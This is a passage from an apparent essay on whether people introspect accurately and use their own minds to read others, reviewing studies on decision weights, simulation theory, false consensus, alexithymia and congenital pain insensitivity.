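Patients did not always offer an explanation. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas", and *Split-Brain* reports that his commentary showed no insight into why he had drawn it. These cases prove that a sincere explanation of an action can be unrelated to its cause, but surgery had kept the relevant information from reaching speech, so they cannot show how often this happens in an intact brain.

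### What people notice at the time

The accuracy of a report may depend mainly on what the person was attending to. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can reliably report whatever is in their short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at any moment. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can put these into words without disturbing the work much. Later, she can report only what she stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. If a researcher asks about something she never attended to, she has to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

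On this account, the shoppers could not report how position had affected them because they had paid no attention to it, although they might have reported comparing one pair with the next. Ericsson and Simon also distrust questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session. By then, people have forgotten most of the details, and repetition may have made the process so automatic that they stopped noticing its steps. They would put more trust in someone who described the particular steps she took to solve a problem than in someone who merely agreed that she had solved it in steps.

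Newell and Shanks turn similar concerns into four requirements for a fair test of awareness. Researchers should ask about information that bears directly on the decision, ask during the decision or soon afterwards, and provide the same cues that people had when deciding. Their questions should also not encourage answers that please the researcher or avoid embarrassment. The stocking experiment arguably failed to ask about the right information, and shoppers may also have denied that position influenced them for fear of looking silly.

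Paying attention does not always make people's reports more accurate, however. MacCoun asked people to evaluate 32 strangers from descriptions of their traits. Some had to think aloud, some had to attend carefully to the task, and others received no special instructions. Participants' reports of what had influenced them were more accurate than chance, but neither thinking aloud nor attending carefully made a significant difference.

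### Reporting decision weights

Most research on decision weights compares what people say with a statistical estimate of how much each piece of information affected their judgements. Early studies found a poor match. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers described by Newell and Shanks, the correlation between stated and estimated weights was only 0.34. People tended to overstate the importance of minor considerations and understate that of major ones. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that the correlations in this literature were above zero at all. They suggested that stockbrokers and clinicians were reciting rules from their training. They proposed testing whether the weights a stockbroker attributed to a colleague predicted the stockbroker's own choices as well as the weights he reported for himself. If so, his report would be no evidence of special awareness.

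People may have trouble reporting their weights partly because they have to put them into numbers. Newell and Shanks report a study in which doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of weights, one of them estimated from their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. They included the right chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is far from perfect, but the doctors had no numbers to remember and had made the decisions ten months earlier.

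Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a much larger test with members of the public. Each participant made 100 choices between two options and then reported how they had made them. The options were imaginary homes to rent in two of the studies and real films in another, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it.

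The researchers first estimated from the choices how each person had decided. In the standard model, a person scores each option as follows:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is how much of an attribute the option has, from 0 to 1, and each w is the decision weight for that attribute. The person tends to choose the option with the higher value. Only about 40% of participants decided this way. The others used shortcuts. Morris and colleagues tested three: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

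The way a person combines attributes can change her choice even if she cares about the same things. Suppose she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Under the standard model, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, A narrowly wins, by 0.415 to 0.405. If she weights the two attributes equally, B wins easily. If she keeps her original weights but considers only which home is better on each attribute, A wins by 0.75 to 0.20.

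Participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. Morris and colleagues then recruited observers, showed each of them all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights and method. The original participants received no payment for accuracy. The correlations in the table are averages over individuals. Random guessing would identify the right method about 17% of the time.

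| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported and estimated weights, correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' reports and estimated weights, correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

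People who used a single attribute had an easy task, since they only had to name it. They made up about half of those who chose homes, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only slightly. When Morris and colleagues considered only the three attributes that mattered most to each person, the average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films, so participants were not merely reporting which attributes they had ignored.

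Participants also described themselves more accurately than the observers described them, even though the observers were paid. Participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Participants were also more accurate about their method, but by a smaller margin. These results are evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about how they choose than an observer does. The test was also stronger than Nisbett and Bellows's, in which observers saw only a summary.

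Most specialists underestimated how accurately people know their own weights. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average. The specialists were right about method, predicting that 36% of participants would identify their own correctly.

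Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is probably measurement error, because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues also found that attention, reasoning ability, experience of choosing homes or films, and how introspective people considered themselves did not reliably predict accuracy. An observer therefore cannot tell from his own sense of insight whether he is one of the accurate ones.

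### Is it introspection?

Participants may have done better than observers without looking inward, by relying on what they already knew about their preferences. A woman who has always hated traffic could say so before seeing any homes, while her observer would have to infer it from her choices. Nisbett and Wilson had recommended asking people for their weights in advance to rule this out, but Morris and colleagues asked only afterwards. They found that people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. Both findings count against this explanation, though Morris and colleagues accept that they do not rule it out. They suggest changing how people choose in a way those people could not foresee, such as with subtle visual cues, and testing whether they can report the change.

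When people interpret others from their own case, how they learned their own motives matters less than whether they are right about them. A woman who knows from experience that she hates traffic can use this to make sense of someone who turns down a flat on a busy road, whether or not she has introspected. But she cannot assume that she would be equally accurate in other situations. The experiment presented every attribute by name in a table, which made each one hard to overlook, whereas someone choosing a real home has no list of the nine things that could influence them. Morris and colleagues also point out that people may be less accurate, or less frank, about choices that involve social prejudice. And because the researchers shuffled the order of the options, their results cannot show whether people would have noticed a tendency to favour the one on the right.

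Even when people choose from tables, they are not always highly accurate about how much each attribute mattered to them. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to choose between imaginary schools that differed in attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people said they gave the attributes and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. To find out how much of the shortfall was measurement error, they simulated people who followed their stated weights exactly. In one study, the correlation was about 0.79 for the simulated people and averaged 0.52 for real people. The simulation may set too high a standard, since the simulated people never chose carelessly, but it suggests that measurement error does not explain the whole shortfall.

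The two sets of correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person could tell which attributes mattered more to them and which mattered less. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, testing whether those who said it mattered more to them actually gave it more weight. A parent could know that she cares more about graduation rates than test scores, yet have little idea whether she cares more about graduation rates than other parents do. An observer needs this comparative knowledge to correct for differences between himself and someone else, and people seem to have less of it. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, Cash and Oppenheimer estimated seven weights from only 14 choices per person, and they assumed that everyone weighed and added the attributes.

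### Using one's own account to interpret someone else

An onlooker might ask himself why he would have taken £50 today, as the worker did, instead of £60 in a month. If he resembles the people who chose homes, he can say fairly accurately how much weight he would give to the delay and to the extra money. This is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues did not test choices about when to be paid, but both considerations are as plain to him as the attributes in their tables.

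He is less likely to know how he chooses, since more than half of the study's participants were wrong about their own method. He may notice only which offer pays more and which pays sooner, and care more about being paid sooner. He would then turn down £600 next month as readily as £60. If he believes that he weighs the amounts, he will conclude that £10 was too little to make the worker wait, and he may advise her employer to offer more. But if she chooses as he does, a larger sum will make no difference.

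The onlooker is least likely to know about influences he has not noticed. Perhaps the worker chose the £50 because the employer mentioned it last, and the onlooker would have done the same. The onlooker may instead decide that he would have chosen it because he wanted cash in hand, and assume the worker wanted that too, when neither of them did. He might avoid this mistake by imagining the choice instead of explaining it, but only if the order of the offers affects imagined choices as it affects real ones. Nisbett and Wilson found reason to doubt that it does, since people who only read about some of their experiments predicted much the same effects that participants had wrongly reported.

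## Do people predict others by running their own decision process?

If people predict others by running their own decision process, their predictions should reflect their own biases, including ones they don't know they have. An impatient onlooker who thinks he is patient would still take the £50 when he imagines the choice, so he would expect the worker to take it. Yet people often fail to predict biases in others that they have themselves. This failure is the basis of the argument from error, the main experimental case against simulation. People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating how similar others are to them, which simulation explains easily.

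### Biases that people share but do not foresee

Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, argue from a comparison with aeroplanes. A model aeroplane will stall in a wind tunnel whether or not the engineer understands why, but her calculations will miss anything her theory leaves out. They call a prediction cognitively penetrable if it depends in this way on what the predictor knows. If people mispredict a decision because they have never heard of the bias behind it, they are probably using a theory rather than running their own decision process.

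One of their examples is an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975. Langer sold $1 tickets for a football pool in an insurance office. She let some buyers choose a ticket and handed one to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back. Buyers who had no choice asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had chosen asked for $8.67. Stich described the two situations to large classes of undergraduates and asked what they would do. Almost none predicted the difference.

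In another example, Lee Ross and colleagues used made-up scores to convince people that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then revealed that the scores were false. Many people still believed they were good or bad at the task. Most people expect such a belief to disappear once the evidence for it is discredited, and a generation of social psychologists had assumed the same when they deceived participants and explained the deception afterwards.

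Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are similarly unaware of how bystanders affect their willingness to help. In their experiments, each person who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room was less likely to help when more people overheard it. Nisbett and Wilson report that participants denied being influenced by the others, although Latané and Darley asked them "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly". Latané and Darley also described the experiments in detail to people who had not taken part, and all of them predicted that the presence of others would not affect what they or anyone else did. If they had run their own decision process on the seizure, once with bystanders and once without, some of them should have noticed a difference.

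Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may not want to admit that something so trivial affects whether they help a person in distress. The observers could therefore have simulated correctly but not reported the result. People have no such motive to misreport the price of a lottery ticket, which is partly why the dispute over simulation came to centre on Langer's experiment.

### Were the inputs wrong?

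Paul Harris and Goldman objected that Stich's students had started by imagining the wrong beliefs and desires. Each of Langer's buyers had experienced only one way of getting a ticket, and several days passed before Langer tried to buy it back. The students heard about both ways and had only a minute or two to imagine them. Stich and Nichols accepted this criticism and designed a better test.

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues first showed that the delay was unnecessary. They gave each of 30 people a ticket in a $30 lottery and let half of them pick theirs from three. Each person spent five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, then named a price for selling the ticket back. Two other groups watched a video of a man going through the same procedure and predicted the price he would ask. He chose his ticket in one version and was handed it in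 the other.

| Average price | No choice of ticket | Choice of ticket |
|---|---|---|
| What ticket holders asked | $1.60 | $6.29 |
| What viewers predicted | $9.37 | $7.82 |
| What viewers predicted, leaving out prices above $15 | $3.47 | $4.62 |

Neither difference between the viewers' predictions was statistically significant. On another task, the same viewers correctly predicted 84% of the man's answers about grammar, scored against the researchers' own judgements. Nichols and colleagues find it plausible that people do predict such answers by simulation, since they can read each sentence and notice whether it sounds right to them.

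Kühberger, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Choice or No Choice*, then ran four experiments under Nichols and colleagues' conditions, and choosing a ticket did not raise its price in any of them. They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, which makes it a poor test of simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that the new participants were presumably Austrian, whereas Langer's and their own were American. They also argued that the effect's rarity did not matter, because their ticket holders had shown it and viewers who saw every detail on video had failed to predict it.

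This second reply works only if the difference between $1.60 and $6.29 was real. Each group had 15 people, and Kühberger and colleagues found that selling prices vary greatly between people. If the difference was due to chance, the viewers who predicted no difference were right. With the highest prices left out, the viewers' predictions also lean in the right direction, by $1.15. The lottery is therefore weak evidence for either side.

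Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, defend the theory more generally by arguing that a calm observer does not reproduce biases that emotion sets off. Their main case is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter ordered people to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of the 40 participants, 26 went on to the strongest shock. Milgram had given a detailed description of the experiment to 14 Yale psychology students, who predicted that between 0 and 3 people in 100 would go that far. But the students were reflecting quietly, with nobody giving them orders, while many of the participants were in distress and three had uncontrollable seizures. Observers who watched from hiding, also under no orders, were as surprised as the students.

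The defence is persuasive for Milgram's experiment and perhaps for the bystanders. It is less persuasive for the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study who favoured the stockings on the right, because the stockings were not upsetting. Short and Riggs suggest that in cases with little emotion, the observer reasons slowly and carefully about a decision the other person made quickly.

If Short and Riggs are right, people may still predict others by simulation, but simulation is less useful for inferring intent. An impatient onlooker who believes he is patient can still work out what the worker wants, provided that his impatience affects his imagined choices as much as his real ones. But if cash tempts him less when he only imagines it, he will simulate someone more patient than he is and make much the same mistake as someone who reasons from a flattering self-description.

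### Errors with a pattern of their own

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, accepts that wrong inputs can explain some errors but thinks that others reveal a mistaken theory. She compares these to a common mistake in physics, where many people draw a curved path for an inner tube leaving a spiral waterslide, as if it would keep turning in the air. Someone who used a scale model might miss the landing spot slightly in any direction, whereas people with a false theory all miss on the same side. But a model can also miss on one side if someone tests it in the wrong conditions, as the calm students may have done with Milgram's experiment. Saxe's argument is therefore strongest for errors that no such mismatch would produce.

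One of Saxe's examples is Ted Ruffman's experiment with four-year-olds. A child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Someone moved a bead from the round dish into a bag under cover, and only the child knew that it was green. Ruffman then asked the child what colour the adult thought the bead was. A child who simulated the adult but forgot to set aside her own knowledge would say green, and one who simulated correctly would say that the adult did not know. Most of the children said red. Saxe thinks they were applying a false rule, that people who don't know something get it wrong.

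Short and Riggs explain the answer without a rule. To take the adult's point of view, the child has to suppress the fact that the bead is green. If she cannot yet suppress it selectively, "green" also becomes unavailable as an answer, which leaves only red. Stich and Nichols had earlier described a result from Heinz Wimmer and colleagues that is harder to explain this way. Two children saw that a container held only chocolate nuts and learned that the experimenter had moved one into a bag. Four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag, but most of them denied that the other child knew, even though simulating that child only required repeating the inference they had just made.

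Saxe's example with adults comes from Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, who asked married people how responsible they were for various good and bad events in the marriage. On average, people claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good. But they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad, and students who had never met the couples expected this even more strongly. Short and Riggs reply that people overestimate their share of everything because they remember their own actions best, and that observers fail to simulate this bias. But observers who leave out a bias should predict no bias, and the spouses and students predicted one that was not there. A general belief that people are self-serving explains this better, and 83% of the students gave a reason of this kind when asked.

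Stich and Nichols later moderated their position. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), they argued that it is not useful to ask whether simulation or theory is correct, because people use the word "simulation" for too many different processes. They thought some of these processes clearly exist, but that it was still controversial whether people feed pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making. According to Saxe, they conceded more in a 2003 book. They noted that people often mispredict biased decisions and perceptual illusions, but seldom mispredict what others will infer from evidence. They took accurate predictions as a strong initial reason to suspect simulation, and inaccurate ones as a reason to suspect something else.

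Saxe rejects the idea that accurate predictions must come from simulation. People keep a rough theory of minds because it usually gives the right answer, so accurate predictions may come from a theory too. She is open to a mixture in which people use general beliefs about minds to choose a simulation's inputs and limit the conclusions they draw from it, though this loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive.

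The 2003 concession resembles Heal's limit on simulation. Both raise the same problem for inferring intent, because an observer is least likely to simulate the biases that hide a person's wants.

### Taking others to be like oneself

Simulation should produce a characteristic error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding back one's own beliefs and desires takes effort, so an observer will often hold back too little and attribute to the other person what she would think or feel herself. One such error is the curse of knowledge, the tendency of children and adults to assume that others know what they themselves know.

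In a well-known test, children hear about a boy called Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a box. His mother moves it to a cupboard while he is out. Three-year-olds tend to say that he will look in the cupboard, where they know it is. Gordon took this as evidence for simulation, but Stich and Nichols point out that these children do not want the chocolate themselves, so they are allowing for Maxi's desire but not his false belief. A child who had learned how desires lead to actions, but not yet how people come to have false beliefs, would give the same answer. Saxe adds that two-year-olds already understand that others want different things, at least a year before they understand that others believe different things. Since children have both beliefs and desires of their own throughout, she attributes the delay to their concepts of these states.

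Adults project their choices onto others, as well as their knowledge. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) describes people's tendency to think their own responses more common than others think them. In one study, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". According to Short and Riggs, students who agreed thought that 60% of their fellow students would too, while those who refused thought that 27% would. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, reports that people who had bought laundry detergent estimated that 69% of others had as well, while people who had not bought any estimated 29%. The true figure was 42%.

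Ross and colleagues also found that people thought a response revealed little about someone's personality if they themselves would have responded the same way. For example, a student who would refuse to wear the sign is more likely than a willing one to look for something unusual about the wearer, such as religious zeal.

Short and Riggs ask what could be stronger evidence for simulation than a tendency to think that others are like oneself. But other processes could produce the same estimates. People might exaggerate agreement to make their choices look reasonable, in which case the effect should be larger when they choose before estimating. FORRT's *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence of this. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) traces part of the effect to how people understand the options, and found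 that it tends to be larger when questions are more open to interpretation. A student who pictures the sign as a joke and one who pictures a jeering crowd are imagining different requests. This would be consistent with both students simulating others, but from different inputs. People might also treat their own choice as evidence about what others choose, without simulating anyone.

### Mispredicting oneself

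People make similar mistakes about themselves when their state changes. Psychologists call it a hot-cold gap when a calm person mispredicts what they would do when hungry, frightened or angry, or the reverse. These mistakes are especially informative because the predictor and the person predicted have the same decision process, so differences between people can't explain them.

Even a state as mild as owning a mug produced such a mistake in an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, which Nichols, Stich and Leslie describe. Students in a university class examined a mug with the university's logo. About half of them imagined owning it and predicted how much money they would accept for it. In one group, the average prediction was $3.73. The experimenters then gave everyone a mug and offered to exchange it for money. The students who had made predictions now wanted $5.40, and the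 others wanted $6.46. This is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie think that simulation cannot account for this, because the students were predicting their own decisions and could easily pretend to own a mug they had just examined. They conclude that the students relied on a theory that leaves out the endowment effect. A defender of simulation could answer that the students imagined owning the mug but not the attachment that comes with it. The experiment does not decide between these explanations, and the students may well have used their own case under either one. Even someone whose theory gives ownership no effect needs a starting price, and the obvious one is what the mug is worth to her now.

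More accurate introspection would probably not have helped the students. By looking inward, they could have learned what the mug was worth to them before they owned it, but they went wrong by relying on that value. They would have done better to remember how they had behaved when someone offered to buy their belongings.

The same mistake can distort an inference about intent. Suppose an onlooker with plenty of savings imagines that his rent is due on Friday. He may not feel the urgency, so he imagines waiting for the £60. He then concludes that the worker took £50 because she was impatient, not because she needed the money. His planner may be exactly like hers, and he may have considered the right goal, but he imagined it too weakly.

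### When is projection sound?

People who make different choices can reasonably differ somewhat about how common those choices are. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of a woman who enjoys Bergman films and thinks they are more popular than her fiancé, who doesn't enjoy them, thinks they are. Her own taste is a sample of one from the population, so it gives her some reason to think this. Similarly, if she had drawn a blue chip from an urn of unknown contents and he had drawn nothing, she would be right to expect more blue chips than he did.

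Robyn Dawes showed how much difference a single case can make. Let p be the share of people who would make a certain choice, and suppose that someone has no idea what p is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. Her best estimate is the average, 1/2. She then makes the choice herself. The probability of her doing so was p, so by Bayes' rule each value of p becomes more credible in proportion to its size. Her beliefs about p now have the density 2p, and her new estimate is

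∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

Someone who makes the other choice arrives at 1/3 by the same reasoning. With no other evidence, their estimates should therefore differ by 33 percentage points, the same as the difference between the estimates of students who agreed to wear the sign and those who refused. At least one of them must be wrong about p, but neither has reasoned badly. Dawes (1999) notes that people call this inference a false consensus effect when the single observation is of oneself.

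The difference should shrink quickly as people learn what others chose. Dawes's assumptions give a person's own choice the same weight as anyone else's. If k out of n other people made the choice, someone who also made it should estimate (k + 2)/(n + 3), and someone who did not should estimate (k + 1)/(n + 3). The table shows the results when half of the others made the choice.

| Other people observed | Estimate by someone who made the choice | Estimate by someone who did not | Difference in points |
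|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 10 | 54% | 46% | 8 |
| 20 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 |

Real estimates do not shrink like this. Krueger and Clement found that people still gave their own answers too much weight after learning about the bias and after receiving feedback on how many others agreed. They did so even when they had data on other people that should have made their own answers almost irrelevant. The 40-point gap between the detergent estimates also looks too large. It is larger than the calculated gap for someone who knows nothing about other shoppers, and most people know something about how others do their washing.

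Projection is therefore most justified when an observer knows little about other people and has no reason to think himself unusual. A man who has noticed that he is more patient than his friends should give his own choice less weight than a single observation when he estimates how many people would take the £50. The observer also has to be right about what he would do. Someone who is sure he would disobey Milgram's experimenter, and has no other evidence, would estimate that two-thirds of people would disobey, but 65% of the participants obeyed to the end.

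If an observer only wants to estimate how common a choice is, he only needs to know what he would do himself. If he once took £50 in the worker's position, he can count himself as one case without knowing why he took it. But to estimate how many people take such offers because they need the money, he has to know whether that was his own reason.

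## Do people with poor access to their own states read others less well?

If people need introspection to read others, those with poor access to their own states should read others less well. This is hard to test because studies often fail to separate having a state, being able to tell that one has it, and having the concept of it. A man who is angry without realising it is failing at introspection, but a woman who knows what pain is without ever having felt it is not, and neither is a baby who is in pain without any concept of it.

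Most of the evidence concerns emotions rather than intentions, though a person's emotions are often a clue to what they intend. An onlooker who noticed that the worker looked anxious as she took the £50 would have some reason to think she needed it for the rent.

### People who cannot identify their own feelings

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. People with high levels of it sometimes confuse feeling angry with feeling hot. Gehdu, Tsantani and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition of facial expressions in autism*, put the rate of high alexithymia at about 5% in the general population and about 50% among autistic people. Researchers had long disagreed about whether autistic people have trouble reading facial expressions, and Geoffrey Bird, Richard Cook and their colleagues thought this overlap might explain why. They proposed that alexithymia, not autism,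 causes the trouble, so a study will find it only if enough of its autistic participants also have alexithymia.

Cook, Brewer and colleagues (2013), in *Alexithymia, not autism, predicts poor recognition of emotional facial expressions*, tested 16 autistic and 16 non-autistic people, with five in each group above the cut-off for alexithymia. Participants saw faces that blended one emotion into another in small steps and said which emotion each face showed. Someone who reads faces precisely will switch from one answer to the other over a narrow range of blends. People with more alexithymia were less precise, with a correlation of 0.52 for disgust and anger (0.41 without one extreme participant) and 0.39 for surprise and fear. The correlations for autistic traits were 0.30 and 0.10, and neither was statistically significant. Alexithymia explained 20.5% and 16.6% of the variation between people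 beyond what age, sex, IQ and autistic traits explained.

The same 32 people then judged whether two faces were identical or slightly different. Alexithymia did not predict how well they did, so people with alexithymia apparently saw the differences between expressions but were less sure what the expressions meant. Their readings were imprecise but did not favour one emotion over another.

Gehdu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 66 autistic people and 66 controls, who named the emotions on faces with and without a surgical mask. The 46 autistic people with high alexithymia scored 0.75 standard deviations below the controls on unmasked faces and 0.95 below on masked ones. The 20 with low alexithymia scored almost exactly the same as the controls. But only six of the controls had high alexithymia, so the study cannot show whether alexithymia has this effect in non-autistic people.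 *Facial emotion recognition in autistic adult females correlates with alexithymia, not autism* (Ola and Gullon-Scott, 2020) found the same pattern among 83 autistic women.

Other results do not fit this pattern. Keating, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger*, found that autistic adults differed from non-autistic adults in recognising anger from facial movement even after allowing for alexithymia. Moraitopoulou, Pickard and colleagues (2024), in *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 184 people aged 10 to 16, 75 of them autistic. Those with more autistic traits were worse at recognising emotions, and alexithymia did not account for this. However, the alexithymia ratings came from parents, who can only guess whether their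 children know what they are feeling. *Dimensions of Alexithymia and Identification of Emotions in Masked and Unmasked Faces* describes three studies of people without a clinical diagnosis, none of which found that alexithymia made masked faces harder to read.

The studies of adults have the opposite problem. They mostly measure alexithymia with a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand their own feelings, and those who understand them least may not know it. Depression and anxiety could also explain part of the link between alexithymia and reading faces. This is one reason Grynberg, Chang and colleagues (2012) set out to review their influence in *Alexithymia and the Processing of Emotional Facial Expressions (EFEs)*.

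Alexithymia may also affect the feelings themselves. Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, showed children emotional video clips while software tracked their faces. Children with more alexithymic traits made fewer expressions. They may have felt as much as the other children but shown less. If they felt less, though, their difficulty began with having the emotion, before any introspection on it.

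*The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* (Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the ability to tell one's own emotions apart from an understanding of emotion concepts. The study tested 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults. Participants looked at pairs of pictures that usually make people angry, happy or sad, and rated how similar the two resulting feelings were, which they could do without naming either one. In a separate task they explained what emotion words meant. Non-autistic people whose own emotions felt more distinct were better at recognising emotions in moving faces. Among autistic people, those who understood the concepts more precisely did better. People may therefore read faces in more than one way, only one of which draws on their own feelings. The test doesn't isolate introspection, because a person who rates anger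 and sadness as similar may be unable to tell them apart, or the two may really feel much alike to her.

The difficulty doesn't seem to extend beyond emotions, which is the point most relevant to inferring intent. Moraitopoulou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Pisani and colleagues that found no reliable link between alexithymia and mindreading on tasks that do not involve emotion. Some earlier studies had found a link, but *Theory of Mind is not Theory of Emotion* argues that one popular mindreading test, in which people choose a word to match a photograph of someone's eyes, may test emotion recognition instead. In that study of 42 people, according to Gehdu and colleagues, alexithymia predicted scores on the test, but autistic traits did not after alexithymia was taken into account.

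So people can apparently be poor at identifying their own feelings and still work out what others believe or are trying to do. This is only limited evidence against Goldman's view, because a man who mistakes anger for feeling hot may still know what he believes and intends. He would be at a disadvantage only where an intention depends on a feeling. For example, if he could not tell temptation from worry in himself, he might struggle to tell which of them led the worker to take the £50.

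### People who lack the feeling itself

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They have no pain to introspect, but they grow up among people who talk about it and react to it. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how well such patients judge the pain of others in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely to see pain in facial expressions. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim showed no reaction, their ratings were lower on average than other people's and varied more from patient to patient.

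Among the patients, those with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but empathy made no such difference among the controls. This suggests that the controls could rely on their own reaction to the sight of an injury, while the patients needed another way to appreciate how much it hurt. The patients had the concept of pain, and nothing suggests that their introspection was poor, but they lacked the experience of pain. This lack mattered most when the other person's behaviour gave no clue to how much pain they were in.

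Brain scans from 2009 support this only in part. According to *Walking a fine line*, seeing others in pain activated the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, which are involved in the emotional side of pain, in both patients and controls. The patients may have been able to simulate how unpleasant pain is, but not how it feels in the body. The BPS's Digest adds that in the patients alone, empathy scores correlated with activity in regions that people use to take another's perspective. Danziger and colleagues thought this might be a way of compensating. Temporarily reduced pain seems to matter less. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, a fake painkilling gel reduced pain in one hand for 45 people, but they rated other people's pain in that hand no lower than in the other.

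Huntington's disease, which gradually destroys parts of the brain, produces a different pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who have difficulty feeling disgust also have difficulty recognising it in faces, although they can still see faces well and know what disgust is. In 2005, Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected several examples of people losing both an emotion and the ability to recognise it in others, and argued that simulation best explains them. If Lisa recognises the disgust in John's face by feeling something like disgust herself, she will lose that ability when she can no longer feel disgust.

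But Huntington's patients can still recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces. Barlassina concluded that people must use both simulation and general knowledge to attribute disgust. The patients born without pain had the reverse problem. They could recognise pain in faces but underrated injuries when nobody reacted to them. This may be because they had their whole lives to learn what a face in pain looks like, while people with Huntington's disease lose a method they have always relied on. Or the disease may damage a mechanism for both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, while people born without pain may have kept the corresponding mechanism for the unpleasantness of pain.

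Paired deficits are evidence that people use their own emotional responses to read others, but not that they introspect those responses. The damage is to the first of Goldman's three stages, in which the observer produces the feeling. The patients therefore have nothing to introspect, and would fail whether or not the second stage, introspection, exists. A clear test would need someone who still felt disgust normally but could not tell that it was disgust. People with alexithymia come closest, but their difficulty extends to feelings in general, and their feelings may also be weaker.

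### What babies learn from their own experience

Children's own experience can change how they read others even in the first year or two of life, before they can be asked to introspect. Babies often look where an adult is looking. At 12 months they no longer do this if the adult's eyes are closed, but they still do it if she is wearing a blindfold, as if she could see through it. Meltzoff and Brooks, in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, suspected that babies respond differently because they have plenty of practice closing their own eyes but none wearing blindfolds.

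They gave some 12-month-olds this practice. For about seven minutes, an experimenter made a game of holding a black cloth between the baby and various toys. A second group played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and a third only played with the cloth on the table. The experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two objects. Over four trials, babies scored a point each time they looked at the same object and lost one each time they looked at the other.

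Eighteen-month-olds usually know that blindfolds block the view. In a second experiment, Meltzoff and Brooks tried to teach them otherwise by having some of them play with a trick cloth that looked opaque but was transparent when held up to the eyes. The table shows the average scores of the 96 younger and 72 older children.

| What the cloth had done | 12-month-olds | 18-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
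| Blocked the child's view | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Let the child see through | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Lain on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

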